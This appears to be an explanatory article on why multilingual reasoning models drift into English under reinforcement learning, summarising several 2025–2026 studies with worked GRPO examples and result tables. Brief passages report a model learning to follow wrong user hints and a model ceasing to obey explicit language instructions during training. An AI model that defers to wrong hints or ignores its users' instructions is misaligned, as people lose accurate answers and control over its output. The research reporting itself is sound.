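# Language drift toward English when reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning

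## How reinforcement learning can change the language a model reasons in

A multilingual language model can read a maths question in Thai, Korean or Ukrainian and work through it in the same language. Developers often train such a model further by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers to practice problems. During this training, the model's written reasoning often shifts into English, even though the questions remain in their original languages and nobody has asked for English.

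In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on maths questions in ten languages. Before this training, when the prompt left the choice of language open, the model answered 59% of Thai questions in Chinese and 41% in Thai. After three passes through the training data, it answered 99.7% of them in English.

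*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), by researchers at the Korean company NAVER, shows a similar answer from one of their own models. The question, in Japanese, asks how many flowers are in a vase with four roses and seven more dahlias than roses. The model replies entirely in English, in numbered steps. It writes "daisies" instead of "dahlias" but gets the right answer, 15.

A model's chain of thought is the step-by-step text it writes before its final answer, and the reasoning language is the language of that text. The target language is the one the model should reason in, normally the language of the question. Drift to English is a rise during training in the share of reasoning that the model writes in English for non-English questions. NAVER's researchers use "cross-lingual collapse" for the general case, in which a model returns to whichever language dominated its early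 training. The phrase "language drift" comes from earlier work in which researchers used reinforcement learning to train agents to communicate with one another. They used it to describe messages that moved away from ordinary human language as the agents got better at their task.

### From pre-training to reinforcement learning

In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a huge collection of text. For most open models, English dominates that text, according to *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes its base model's pre-training text as mostly Chinese and English, with a substantial amount of mathematics and code. After pre-training, a model can already write plausible solutions to many problems, and it will usually have seen far more solutions in English than in Thai.

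In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model questions with written solutions, and training raises the probability of each token in those solutions. Developers therefore choose the language the model learns to reason in. If the solutions reason in Thai, the model learns to reason in Thai. DeepSeek-AI skipped SFT for one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover by itself.

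Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only questions whose final answers a program can check, not written solutions. DeepSeek-AI left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because their correctness is hard to determine. The model writes its own attempts, and the program compares each final answer with the reference, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Many training runs add a reward for layout, such as putting the answer in a box. If the reward depends only on correctness, the text between the question and the final answer can change freely, including its language.

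Most of the experiments on drift use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model samples a group of complete answers, or rollouts: 16 in DeepSeek's runs, and eight in those of Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*. GRPO then gives each rollout an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A rollout has a positive advantage if it did better than the model's average attempt at the same question. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in that rollout, which makes the model more likely to write something similar again. A negative advantage lowers their probability, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a larger update. Some experiments instead use Proximal Policy Optimization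 (PPO), an older algorithm that relies on a second model trained to predict the reward, whereas GRPO compares each rollout only with its group.

Two mechanisms limit how far training changes the model. GRPO clips the update once a token's probability has changed too much since sampling, and a penalty increases as the model diverges from a reference copy of itself. Neither does much to preserve the original reasoning language, because small changes add up. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, and Dobler and colleagues trained without the penalty.

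### Eight answers to a Thai question

Suppose the model samples eight rollouts for one Thai question. Four are in Thai, one of them correct, and four are in English, three of them correct. The rewards are four ones and four zeros, so their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. The English advantages sum to 3 − 1 = +2 and the Thai ones to 1 − 3 = −2. The update therefore pushes the model from Thai towards English on this question, although the rewards depended only on final answers.

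If two of the four rollouts in each language are correct instead, the mean and standard deviation stay the same, but both sums are zero. The model can still learn which solutions work, but the update favours neither language. This is true even when English is more common. With six English rollouts, three of them correct, and two Thai rollouts, one of them correct, both sums are again zero. A reward based on correctness alone selects for English only where English rollouts succeed more often than the others.

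A little algebra gives the English sum for any group of English and Thai rollouts:

(n_E × n_T / n) × (p_E − p_T) / std(r)

The numbers of English and Thai rollouts are n_E and n_T, their total is n, and p_E and p_T are the shares of each that are correct. The Thai sum is the same number with the opposite sign. For the first group above, the formula gives (4 × 4 / 8) × (0.75 − 0.25) / 0.5 = +2. The group favors the language with the higher success rate. The first factor is zero when either language is missing from the group and largest when the two are evenly split. If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group favors neither language. Dobler and colleagues used a variant of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, which would shrink the sums in the first group to +1 and −1 without changing their signs.

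*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar rule for any behaviour under GRPO. In each batch, a behaviour's log-weight (the logarithm of its weight in the model's output) increases in proportion to its frequency multiplied by its mean advantage. In the first group, English has a frequency of 0.5 and a mean advantage of +0.5, so it gains 0.25 times a learning constant, and Thai loses the same amount. A rare language gains slowly at first, even if reasoning in it often succeeds, then faster as it becomes more common.

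The general law behind the example comes from Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. Take any trait that an observer can score from the question and the output alone, and average the score over the model's outputs. One training step changes that average by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where s is the trait score of an output and ω is the factor by which the step multiplied that output's probability. The covariance is positive when outputs with more of the trait gained more probability. This is a form of the Price equation, with which evolutionary biologists describe how a trait spreads through a population. Reasoning language fits the definition, since an English paragraph stays English whatever later happens to the model that wrote it.

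Soubki and colleagues first ran a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible outputs for each. The reward depended on a hidden quality, and they tracked an unrewarded trait that was correlated with it. The trait rose where the correlation was positive and fell where it was negative. They then trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a hint from the user in each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test questions. Neither experiment studied language, but the habit of following hints spread because it usually accompanied correct answers, and English could spread the same way, as in the eight-rollout example.

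In their simulation, a trait that appears in no output can neither rise nor fall. The Thai case above is consistent with this, even though the Qwen model never chose English for Thai questions before training, because Wu and colleagues instructed the model to write four of every five rollouts in randomly chosen languages, including English. Training could therefore reinforce English from the start. Dobler and colleagues accounted for this condition by testing rewards for reasoning in the question's language only where the model already used that language in at least 2.5% of its initial answers. At a rate of 2.5%, a group of eight rollouts has about an 18% chance of including at least one in that language.

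A single group of rollouts is weak evidence that one language works better than another. If a model answers a question correctly half the time in both English and Thai, four rollouts in each language will tie on the number correct in only 27% of groups. In the rest, luck will push the model toward one language or the other. These pushes mostly cancel over thousands of groups, so luck is a poor explanation for shifts that keep ending in English. A real gap in success could come from weaker skill in the target language, or from a length limit that cuts off responses in languages whose text takes more tokens.

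NAVER's researchers report in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* that English attempts often solved Korean questions more reliably than Korean attempts did. The pair of rollouts they print as an illustration does not show this gap, because the Korean and English rollouts both correctly give 32 as the combined age of two brothers, and two correct rollouts in the same group get the same advantage. The evidence for the gap has to come from success rates over many rollouts.

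A correctness-only reward also does not always cause drift. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek and then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded accuracy alone. Its fidelity to Greek afterwards was still 98.2%. This would happen if the model succeeded equally often in Greek and English, or if it produced almost no English rollouts after the fine-tuning.

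### Measuring the reasoning language

The language of a maths solution is hard to identify because mathematical notation looks much the same in every language. In a model's raw output, this notation consists largely of Latin letters, used in variable names and in typesetting commands such as "frac" for a fraction. Counting these letters would make a purely Greek solution appear partly English. Researchers therefore remove the formulas first, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos remove program code for the same reason.

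The simplest measure counts words by script. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, a program splits the remaining text into words and identifies each word's script, such as Korean, Latin or Cyrillic. The target word ratio is the share of words in the target language. A word that mixes Latin letters with another script counts separately as code-switching, a change of language within one chain of thought. DeepSeek used a similar ratio as a reward. The method takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but it cannot distinguish Spanish from English because both use the Latin alphabet.

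Kirouane and Petrocheilos count letters instead of words, and report both the median Greek share and the fraction of chains of thought that are at least 90% Greek. They note that a short mid-text switch into another language barely changes a ratio computed over the whole text. To find such switches, they labelled the language of each sentence by hand in about 150 chains of thought per condition.

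Language classifiers, programs that guess the language of a passage from its spelling and vocabulary, can distinguish languages that share a script. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) remove the formulas from each answer, cut the text into sentence-like segments, and keep at most 60, spread evenly so that both the beginning and the end of a long text count. A classifier called langid then labels the language of each segment. An answer adheres to the target language if at least half of its segments are in that language, and language adherence is the share of answers that do.

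This yes-or-no rule makes models easy to compare, but it treats an answer that is 45% English the same as one wholly in Thai. The classifier can also recognise only the languages on its candidate list. Li and colleagues first limited the list to six languages, and had to extend it before the classifier could recognise any of the five others they tested later.

Li and colleagues checked their classifier by using another language model as a judge to estimate how much of each text was in the target language. The judge rescored 609 non-English chains of thought without access to the classifier's results. Its estimates correlated with the classifier's at 0.979 and differed from them by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The two methods work differently and are unlikely to share the same errors, so their agreement is good evidence that the classifier measures language rather than some quirk of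 mathematical text.

English technical terms inflate the count of English even after formulas are removed. NAVER's researchers show a Korean solution about a lemon tree's profits with the English headings "Initial Investment" and "Annual Revenue". In a Chinese solution about the shortest route between four points, the Latin letters come from the labels A to D and the name of Dijkstra's algorithm. According to the researchers, such headings and terms account for much of the English in answers that otherwise stay in the target language, where English often makes up 15–20% of the words. A share of that size therefore does not prove drift, but headings and labels could not explain a rise from a few per cent to 90%.

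Four collections of maths problems recur in the experiments:

- GSM8K contains grade-school word problems in English, 1,319 of them in its test portion.
- MGSM consists of 250 GSM8K test problems that native speakers translated into ten other languages.
- MATH500 has 500 harder and more varied problems in English, and translations into several languages now exist.
- PolyMath offers 9,000 problems across 18 languages, at four levels of difficulty.

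Dobler and colleagues consider PolyMath's easiest level roughly comparable to MGSM, but they sometimes found very different trends at the harder levels, so a result on school arithmetic may not carry over to competition problems.

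## A Qwen model trained to reason in ten languages that ended in English

Wu and colleagues at Zhejiang University and Alibaba wanted to know whether a model would get better at reasoning if it practised in many languages, so they designed a version of GRPO, called polyGRPO, to train it that way. The prompts specified each of ten languages equally often, but the model still ended up answering nearly everything in English.

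The idea came from a test that Wu and colleagues ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any training. They gave the model the same MGSM questions with prompts that either fixed the response language or let the model choose it. When the language was fixed, the model scored higher on average in Chinese than in English. No fixed language was best for every question language, and the model often did better when it could choose than when it was told to answer in English.

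Part of the apparent benefit of using other languages may be luck. Wu and colleagues highlight the best fixed language for each set of questions, but even if all ten languages were equally good, chance would tend to inflate the highest of ten scores on 250 questions. At 80% accuracy, it could raise that score by up to about four points. The average lead of Chinese over English is less affected because it pools all the questions, and that lead may help explain what happened in training.

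### How polyGRPO works

The 18,140 training questions come from a set that She, Zou and colleagues (2024) assembled in *MAPO* for a different training method. The set contains about 1,700 arithmetic problems in English and their translations into Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Thai. Each epoch (one pass through the training data) therefore includes each problem about ten times, in different languages.

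The model writes five rollouts for each question. The prompt for one leaves the language open, and the prompts for the other four each name a language drawn at random from the ten. A rollout earns one point for a correct final answer and another for following the required layout, which includes at least 100 characters of reasoning. Whether a rollout uses the language named in its prompt does not affect its reward. The advantage formula then compares all five rollouts, whatever their languages.

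Suppose the question is in Thai, the free rollout is in Chinese, and the other four follow instructions to write in Thai, German, English and Swahili. All five have the right layout, but the Swahili answer is wrong. The rewards are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1, with a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The four correct rollouts get an advantage of +0.5 and the Swahili one gets −2, so the update makes the model less likely to write that Swahili text when a prompt asks for Swahili. If the model had ignored the instruction and solved the problem in English, all five rewards would have been equal and the group would have had no effect, so the model can avoid the risk of answering in a weak language without losing any reward.

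The main run lasted five epochs. Wu and colleagues noticed the model moving towards English and extended the run to ten epochs, or 700 steps, to follow the change.

### From Thai to Chinese to English

After each epoch they recorded which languages the model chose for the Thai and Bengali training questions when the prompt left the choice open.

| | Thai questions: answers in Chinese | Thai questions: answers in English | Bengali questions: answers in Chinese | Bengali questions: answers in English |
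|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.2% | 0% | 8.4% | 90.0% |
| Epoch 1 | 82.4% | 17.2% | 67.7% | 31.9% |
| Epoch 2 | 28.1% | 71.8% | 2.7% | 96.9% |
| Epoch 3 | under 1% | 99.7% | under 1% | 99.8% |
| Epoch 10 | under 1% | 99.8% | under 1% | 99.9% |

Thai made up the rest of the answers to Thai questions before training, but it had almost disappeared after one epoch. Bengali's share was only 1.6% to begin with. The other languages seem to have followed a similar path. Across all the training questions, free-choice answers were 47% English and 42% Chinese in epoch 1, and 83% English by epoch 2.

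The Bengali results do not fit a simple drift toward English. The model initially answered nine in ten Bengali questions in English. One epoch of training moved most of those answers into Chinese, and the next moved them back. English went from 11 times as common as Chinese to half as common, and then to 36 times as common. With about 1,700 questions per language, sampling error is around one percentage point, far too small to explain these swings. However, they come from a single training run, and another run might have gone differently.

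If reinforcement learning steadily pulled the model towards English because English dominated its early training, the Bengali share should have risen from 90% and stayed high, but it fell to 32%. The model's pre-training text and its tokeniser (the component that cuts text into tokens) stayed the same throughout, so neither can explain the reversal without another factor that changed between the first epoch and the second.

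The relative success of the two languages could have changed during training. Chinese had the higher average accuracy on the MGSM test beforehand, so a reward for correct answers might well have favoured Chinese at first, and English would then have had to overtake it. This is a guess, because Wu and colleagues do not report success rates for each response language during training, but it could be checked by measuring them.

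The layout reward is another possible influence. Chinese needs far fewer characters than English to express the same thing, so a terse Chinese solution to an easy arithmetic problem could fall short of the 100-character minimum when the English version would pass. If the model's solutions became shorter during training, this rule would have begun to penalize Chinese. Layout scores by language would settle the question, but they are also missing.

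For Thai questions, the first English answers had to come from the instructed rollouts. With four languages drawn at random from ten, about 34% of groups would include an instruction to write in English if repeats were allowed, and 40% if they were not. Chinese and Swahili came up just as often, so the instructions did not favor English over either.

### Evidence from the English-only baseline

For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained the same model on the same multilingual questions but set it up to generate only English responses, a baseline they call GRPO. They report that it gave some early responses in languages such as Chinese and Swahili but soon reasoned only in English. Since English was the intended output, this result is weak evidence that a model would drift to English without such a setup.

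The baseline is more useful for showing how far training in one situation carries over to another. Wu and colleagues measured every model's language adherence on MGSM, using prompts that didn't specify a language. Training in English alone cut adherence from 80% to 1.6% for German, from 98% to 1.6% for Spanish and from 95% to 0.4% for Russian. The English-instructed rollouts in polyGRPO could likewise have led the model to use English when the prompt didn't specify a language.

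Chinese was the exception, as the baseline still answered 74.4% of Chinese questions in Chinese, down from 100%. After polyGRPO the figure was 0.4%, even though polyGRPO included regular practice in Chinese. One explanation is that the baseline produced few Chinese rollouts for the updates to discourage, whereas polyGRPO compared Chinese rollouts with English ones in the same groups and made any that did worse less likely. If so, practising a language without rewarding its use can reduce that use more than not practising it at all.

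### When the model stopped obeying instructions

Wu and colleagues also tracked whether the model used the language each prompt named. Compliance started high but declined gradually during training, and by epoch 5 most of the reasoning was in English whatever the instruction. Their score counts every rollout where the model may choose its language as compliant. A model that wrote only English would still score about 28%, because a fifth of rollouts allow any language and a tenth of the rest ask for English.

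When free to choose its language, the model was already answering Thai and Bengali questions in English more than 99% of the time by epoch 3. Its obedience to explicit language instructions took longer to fade. Wu and colleagues note that the model kept inserting terms and names from the question's language into its English text.

Wu and colleagues also plot entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. Under polyGRPO, entropy started well above the baseline's, fell steadily until it was below the baseline's, and later settled at a similar level. They attribute the high start to the variety of languages in the rollouts, and the eventual match to both models' reliance on English.

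This fits the language figures but adds little to them, because entropy tends to fall in RLVR even without a change of language. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the entropy of models' responses declines over training, and that the diversity of the training data and the clipping threshold are among the factors that affect it. Token-level entropy is also a poor measure of how many languages a model uses. After an instruction to write in Swahili, for example, a model may put nearly all its probability on Swahili words but spread it across many of them.

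### Choosing English and needing English

Wu and colleagues tested whether the model had lost its other languages or just stopped using them by adding a prefix that set the response language. The trained model then answered in the question's language 99.1% of the time on average, with Swahili lowest at 89.6%. It could still use its other languages, and in most of them it had improved. With the prefix, accuracy on Thai questions rose from 74.4% before polyGRPO to 79.2% after it.

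Reasoning in the question's language lowered the trained model's accuracy only slightly, from an MGSM average of 75.9% without the prefix to 74.3% with it. The gap was widest in Telugu, Bengali and German, at 2 to 4.5 points. On Chinese questions, the model scored 85.2% when it reasoned in Chinese and 84.8% without the prefix, when it reasoned in English.

On MGSM, Chinese reasoning did as well as English on Chinese questions, yet the model dropped it almost completely. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a correctness reward moves a model to English only where English works better. English may have worked better earlier in training or on the training problems. The habit of using English may also have spread from languages where English did work better, since the same weights handle every language and the habit had already spread readily in the baseline.

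Wu and colleagues then tried a language reward, adding a point whenever a classifier detected that the reasoning was in the prompt's language. When the model was free to choose its reasoning language, adherence on MGSM averaged 52.3%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary polyGRPO and 68.4% for the untrained model. The reward worked unevenly across languages. The model trained with it used Thai for 99.6% of Thai questions and Chinese for 98.8% of Chinese ones, but Russian for only 28.4% of Russian questions and Bengali for 1.6% of Bengali ones. Average accuracy was 74.4%, one and a half percentage points below ordinary polyGRPO.

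This model's accuracy dropped to 66.0% with explicit language instructions. The adherence figures reported with this result are identical, in all eleven languages, to those for ordinary polyGRPO with the prefix. This looks like a copying error, so there is some doubt about which model the figures describe. Wu and colleagues present the language-reward experiment as preliminary, and suggest that the size of the reward and whether it applies to single tokens or whole answers may both matter.

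### Accuracy and model size

On MGSM, polyGRPO averaged 75.9% across eleven languages, compared with 73.0% for the English-only baseline and 67.2% for the untrained model. It beat the baseline in ten languages and tied with it in Swahili. On English questions alone it scored 94.0% against 90.4%, a difference of nine questions out of 250. That would be weak evidence by itself, but the lead recurs across the other benchmarks:

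| | English-only GRPO: English questions | polyGRPO: English questions | English-only GRPO: all languages | polyGRPO: all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 74.8% | 76.8% | 63.2% | 64.9% |
| PolyMath, medium level | 26.4% | 29.6% | 23.4% | 25.2% |
| X-CSQA | 75.5% | 82.0% | 57.1% | 60.5% |

X-CSQA tests common sense instead of mathematics. The untrained model scored 77.1% on its English questions. The baseline scored lower than that after training, while polyGRPO scored almost five points higher. Both trained models wrote mostly in English by the end of training, so polyGRPO's advantage probably came from the multilingual practice earlier in training and not from using several languages at test time.

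The improvement over the untrained model is less certain. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* reports an average gain of 6.72 points on the English questions of four benchmarks. That calculation uses an MGSM score of 81.2% for the untrained model, but the paper's results by language give 89.2%. Using the higher score reduces the gain to 4.7 points but does not change the comparison with the baseline.

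Wu and colleagues also repeated the training on models of different sizes with parts of the method removed. The table gives average accuracy on MGSM for the models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.4% | 67.2% |
| English-only GRPO | 61.7% | 73.0% |
| polyGRPO | 64.7% | 75.9% |
| Every rollout free to choose its language | 64.9% | 70.4% |
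| Every rollout told which language to use | 59.3% | 75.6% |
| No layout reward | 61.6% | 71.7% |

The best mixture of free and dictated language choice depends on model size. The 3-billion-parameter model did as well with free choice alone as with full polyGRPO, but lost more than five points when every prompt dictated a language. Dictating a language in every prompt made almost no difference to the 7-billion-parameter model, which fell below the English-only baseline with free choice alone. Small models may struggle to reason in languages they would not choose, and so learn little from rollouts in a dictated language.

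A still smaller version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 51.0% with polyGRPO and 47.2% with the baseline, but its training was fragile. With ten rollouts per question instead of five, accuracy fell to 15.2%, below the untrained model's 26.1%, and the output filled with garbled text. Wu and colleagues attribute this to too much exposure to languages the model barely knew. Training on five languages instead of ten gave accuracies from 15.6% to 47.6%, depending on which five they drew. Given swings this large, a difference of a point or two between single runs is weak evidence, at least at this size.

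The most interesting of these runs for studying drift is the one that let the model choose its language in every rollout. The model had no instruction to write in English, so a shift to English would have been spontaneous. Wu and colleagues report the run's accuracy but not the languages the model used.

### The decline after epoch 5

PolyGRPO's accuracy on English MGSM questions peaked at epoch 5 of ten and then declined. Wu and colleagues suggest this was probably because the model had moved to English-only responses, which "may limit further improvement". On this reading, the model stopped improving because its rollouts offered less variety of approaches once they were all in English.

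The timing offers some support, since the model had largely stopped following language instructions by epoch 5. But its free-choice answers to Thai and Bengali questions were already almost entirely in English two epochs earlier, with no such decline. The model also answered English questions in English 100% of the time before training and 99.6% after, so any harm would have to come indirectly, through less varied practice.

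Results for other languages are stronger evidence against the explanation. Wu and colleagues report consistent improvement on questions in Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish over the extended run, and the model was answering those in English too. If all-English rollouts were holding it back, it is unclear why only its performance on English questions would suffer. In experiments by Dobler and colleagues, models rewarded for reasoning in English did better on average than models rewarded for reasoning in the question's language, by 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points depending on the model. Their comparison does not address variety within a training run, but it gives no sign that reasoning only in English is a handicap in general.

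The decline may have more ordinary causes. The model had trained on each arithmetic problem about 50 times by epoch 5, counting translations, and about 100 times by epoch 10, so it may have begun to overfit. Chance could also explain much of the decline. The English score is based on 250 questions, and at 94% accuracy its standard error is about 1.5 points, or four questions. The highest of ten such scores is usually partly luck, so the scores after it tend to be lower. The average for the other six languages is based on six times as many answers, so it should vary less. A run that kept its rollouts multilingual beyond epoch 5 would test the idea properly.

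### What the experiment leaves untested

Wu and colleagues call the final shift to English "a likely result of data imbalance or tokenization bias" in the original model, but they mention this only in passing and test neither cause. Some of their runs could have helped narrow down the cause. In one, the ten languages for the instructed rollouts were Arabic, Basque, Bengali, Hindi, Swahili, Telugu, Thai, Turkish, Urdu and Vietnamese, with no English or Chinese. If the model had still moved to English, instructions to write English could not have been the source. But for this run too, they report only accuracy and not which language the model used.

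They also trained Meta's Llama3-8B-Instruct for a single epoch. Its MGSM average reached 68.1%, compared with 64.6% for its English-only baseline, but they don't report its language shares. The evidence for a shift through Chinese to English therefore comes from one Qwen model, which was already unusually good at Chinese.

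## Llama, Qwen and OLMo models trained on translated school maths

In the polyGRPO experiment, some prompts included an instruction to write in English. In *Cross-lingual Collapse*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions in one language at a time and never asked for English. They trained one model, Meta's small open Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on grade-school arithmetic in Ukrainian. Between training steps 100 and 250, the share of Ukrainian words in its rollouts collapsed and English became the dominant language.

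Accuracy on Ukrainian test questions jumped in the same 150 steps. Over the whole run it rose from 53.8% to 70.9%. By the end, 96.8% of the model's words were English and 0.3% were Ukrainian. The researchers illustrate the change with two answers: at step 100 the model reasons in Ukrainian and gets the problem wrong, and at step 200 it reasons in English and gets it right.

The timing suggests that switching to English made the model more accurate, but doesn't prove it. Reinforcement learning also improves a model's arithmetic, and some of that improvement could have coincided with the switch by chance. A fairer test would continue training the model while keeping it in Ukrainian. Park and colleagues did several such runs while looking for ways to prevent the drift.

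### Three models and five languages

The NAVER study, whose later version is titled *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, was run by researchers from NAVER Cloud and the Korean university KAIST. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to translate GSM8K training questions into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian. A second program scored the translations, and GPT-4o redid any that scored too low. The researchers also checked that every number in the English original appeared unchanged in the translation.

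The prompt is written in the language of the question and instructs the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. It doesn't specify a reasoning language, and the reward depends only on the answer, so any English in the rollouts is neither requested nor directly rewarded.

Besides Llama, the main experiments used Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a smaller relative of the model Wu and colleagues trained, and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct from the Allen Institute for AI. The table shows results for three of the five languages, with each model tested on GSM8K test questions in the language it was trained on.

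| Language | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Target word ratio before | Target word ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | OLMo 1B | 25.5% | 59.8% | 75.8% | 0.3% |
| Chinese | Llama 3B | 62.0% | 69.4% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| Chinese | Qwen 1.5B | 62.1% | 63.4% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| Korean | OLMo 1B | 6.6% | 46.5% | 93.7% | 14.3% |
| Korean | Llama 3B | 46.8% | 61.3% | 90.5% | 82.4% |
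| Korean | Qwen 1.5B | 38.7% | 42.2% | 96.7% | 94.3% |
| Ukrainian | OLMo 1B | 7.4% | 45.2% | 75.8% | 0.3% |
| Ukrainian | Llama 3B | 53.8% | 70.9% | 97.9% | 0.3% |
| Ukrainian | Qwen 1.5B | 34.8% | 39.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% |

OLMo drifted in every language and gained the most accuracy. It had the most to gain, since before training it could solve 71% of the questions in English but only 7% in Korean or Ukrainian. Writing in English did not completely close that gap. OLMo still had to understand the Korean questions, and after its Korean training it solved 46.5% of them, compared with 73.1% of the English ones.

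Llama and Qwen kept writing in Chinese and mostly kept writing in Korean. In Ukrainian, Llama switched to English but Qwen did not. After training on Thai questions, Llama still wrote 84.1% of its words in Thai, while Qwen wrote only 8.3%. Llama's accuracy rose by 16.3 points in Thai and by 17.1 points in Ukrainian, where it had switched to English, so a model can improve a great deal without changing language.

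Several of the figures are inconsistent. OLMo's Chinese and Ukrainian runs have identical word ratios before and after training, which looks like a copying error. For Llama's Ukrainian run, an appendix table implies that 97.9% of the words were Ukrainian before training, while the main table implies that 16.0% were English, and these shares add up to more than 100%. After that run, Llama's Ukrainian share on the harder MATH500 questions is 0.9% in one table and 5.6% in another. Qwen's reported Korean share on MATH500 after training on Korean GSM8K ranges from 80.3% to 88.0%. These discrepancies couldn't make a collapse look like stability or the reverse, but they make differences of a few points in this study unreliable.

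### The explanation from language resources

Park and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning amplifies the imbalance between languages in a model's pre-training text, so a model stops using a language more readily if it has seen less of it. Llama's results in three languages fit this well. The target word ratio fell by 1.4 points in Chinese, 8.1 in Korean and 97.6 in Ukrainian.

To show that Ukrainian is a low-resource language, the paper cites *CCNet* (2019), which sorted one month's snapshot of the public web by language. It found 532 billion tokens of English, 92 billion of Chinese, 55 billion of Japanese, 7.6 billion of Korean, 2.74 billion of Thai and 2.67 billion of Ukrainian. Each model kept reasoning in either Thai or Ukrainian but not both, a difference that the nearly equal amounts of text don't explain.

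A snapshot of the web is only a rough guide to any one model's training data, so the argument might still work if Llama was trained on much more Thai than Ukrainian and Qwen the reverse. There is some support for this in Llama's case. Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B* (2024), a model card that also covers the 3-billion-parameter version, lists eight officially supported languages, including Thai but not Ukrainian. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that Meta did not optimise the earlier Llama 3 models, which had the same eight languages, for use in others. Llama may therefore have had extra training in Thai after pre-training. But Llama also largely kept Chinese and Korean, which aren't on the list.

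The Qwen model lost Thai and kept Ukrainian, the opposite of what its list of supported languages would suggest. Qwen (2024), the team at Alibaba that developed the model, advertises support for "over 29 languages" and names 13, including Thai but not Ukrainian. The list ends with "and more", so the team may well have trained the model on plenty of Ukrainian.

The way the researchers measured language may explain part of this puzzle. Counting words by script doesn't distinguish Ukrainian from Russian, since both use Cyrillic. If Qwen had answered Ukrainian questions in Russian, one of its advertised languages, the answers would have counted as Ukrainian. However, Park and colleagues praise Qwen for writing even headings and technical terms in Ukrainian, which makes a complete switch to Russian less likely. Thai has no spaces between words, so a program that splits text only at spaces and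 punctuation would count a whole Thai clause as one word and exaggerate the share of English in a mixed answer. Neither problem affects the Llama results much, since almost all of Llama's words on Ukrainian questions ended up in Latin script.

The first version of the paper included another model, HyperCLOVA X 1.5B, which NAVER had pre-trained with a strong emphasis on Korean. After training on Korean GSM8K, 98.2% of its words were still Korean. This fits the argument from resources, but the model also had little reason to change. Before training it solved 60.7% of the questions in Korean and 64.6% in English, and on MATH500 it did about equally well in both. A correctness-only reward would hardly have favoured English. (The text of that version also describes a loss of 8.3 points in the Korean share on MATH500, where the table has a gain of 0.3.)

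If the amount of training text matters mainly because it makes a model better at reasoning in a language, then the gap in skill between English and that language should predict drift better than the amount of text does. But the gap can't fully explain drift. Before reinforcement learning, Llama scored 33 points higher on English questions than on Korean ones and 26 points higher than on Ukrainian ones, yet it stopped reasoning in Ukrainian, where the gap was smaller. Qwen's gap between English and Ukrainian was 39 points, and it kept reasoning in Ukrainian.

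### How much English the models wrote before training

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce English that appears in the rollouts, and the four puzzling runs are consistent with this. Each model abandoned the language in which it was already writing more English. Llama abandoned Ukrainian, and before training English made up 16.0% of its words on Ukrainian questions and 6.1% on Thai ones. Qwen abandoned Thai, and its English shares were 9.4% on Thai questions and 0.7% on Ukrainian ones.

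The clearest case is Qwen's Ukrainian run, where English would probably have worked far better, but if the model almost never answered in English, no group of rollouts could show the advantage. The share of English words is an imperfect measure of how often it did. If 16% of the words are English, the model may be writing one answer in six entirely in English, or it may be putting English headings on every answer. Only the first would let GRPO compare English and Ukrainian solutions directly. Classifying whole rollouts by language at the start of training would show which it was.

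Park and colleagues also trained two larger models on Chinese and Korean GSM8K. The results show that the starting amount of English isn't enough on its own to explain the drift toward English.

| Model and language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | English words before | English words after | Target word ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, Chinese | 49.7% | 83.3% | 4.1% | 87.7% | 0.3% |
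| OLMo-2-7B, Korean | 12.8% | 71.1% | 7.3% | 89.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chinese | 83.0% | 91.3% | 13.2% | 7.8% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 68.3% | 76.2% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 92.4% |

On Chinese questions, the larger Llama used three times as much English as the larger OLMo at the start of training. Llama then shifted slightly towards Chinese, while OLMo switched almost entirely to English. The difference in how well each model solved problems in the two languages helps explain this. OLMo solved about 82% of the same problems in English, 33 points more than in Chinese. Llama already solved 83% of them in Chinese, so it could have gained at most 17 points by using English.

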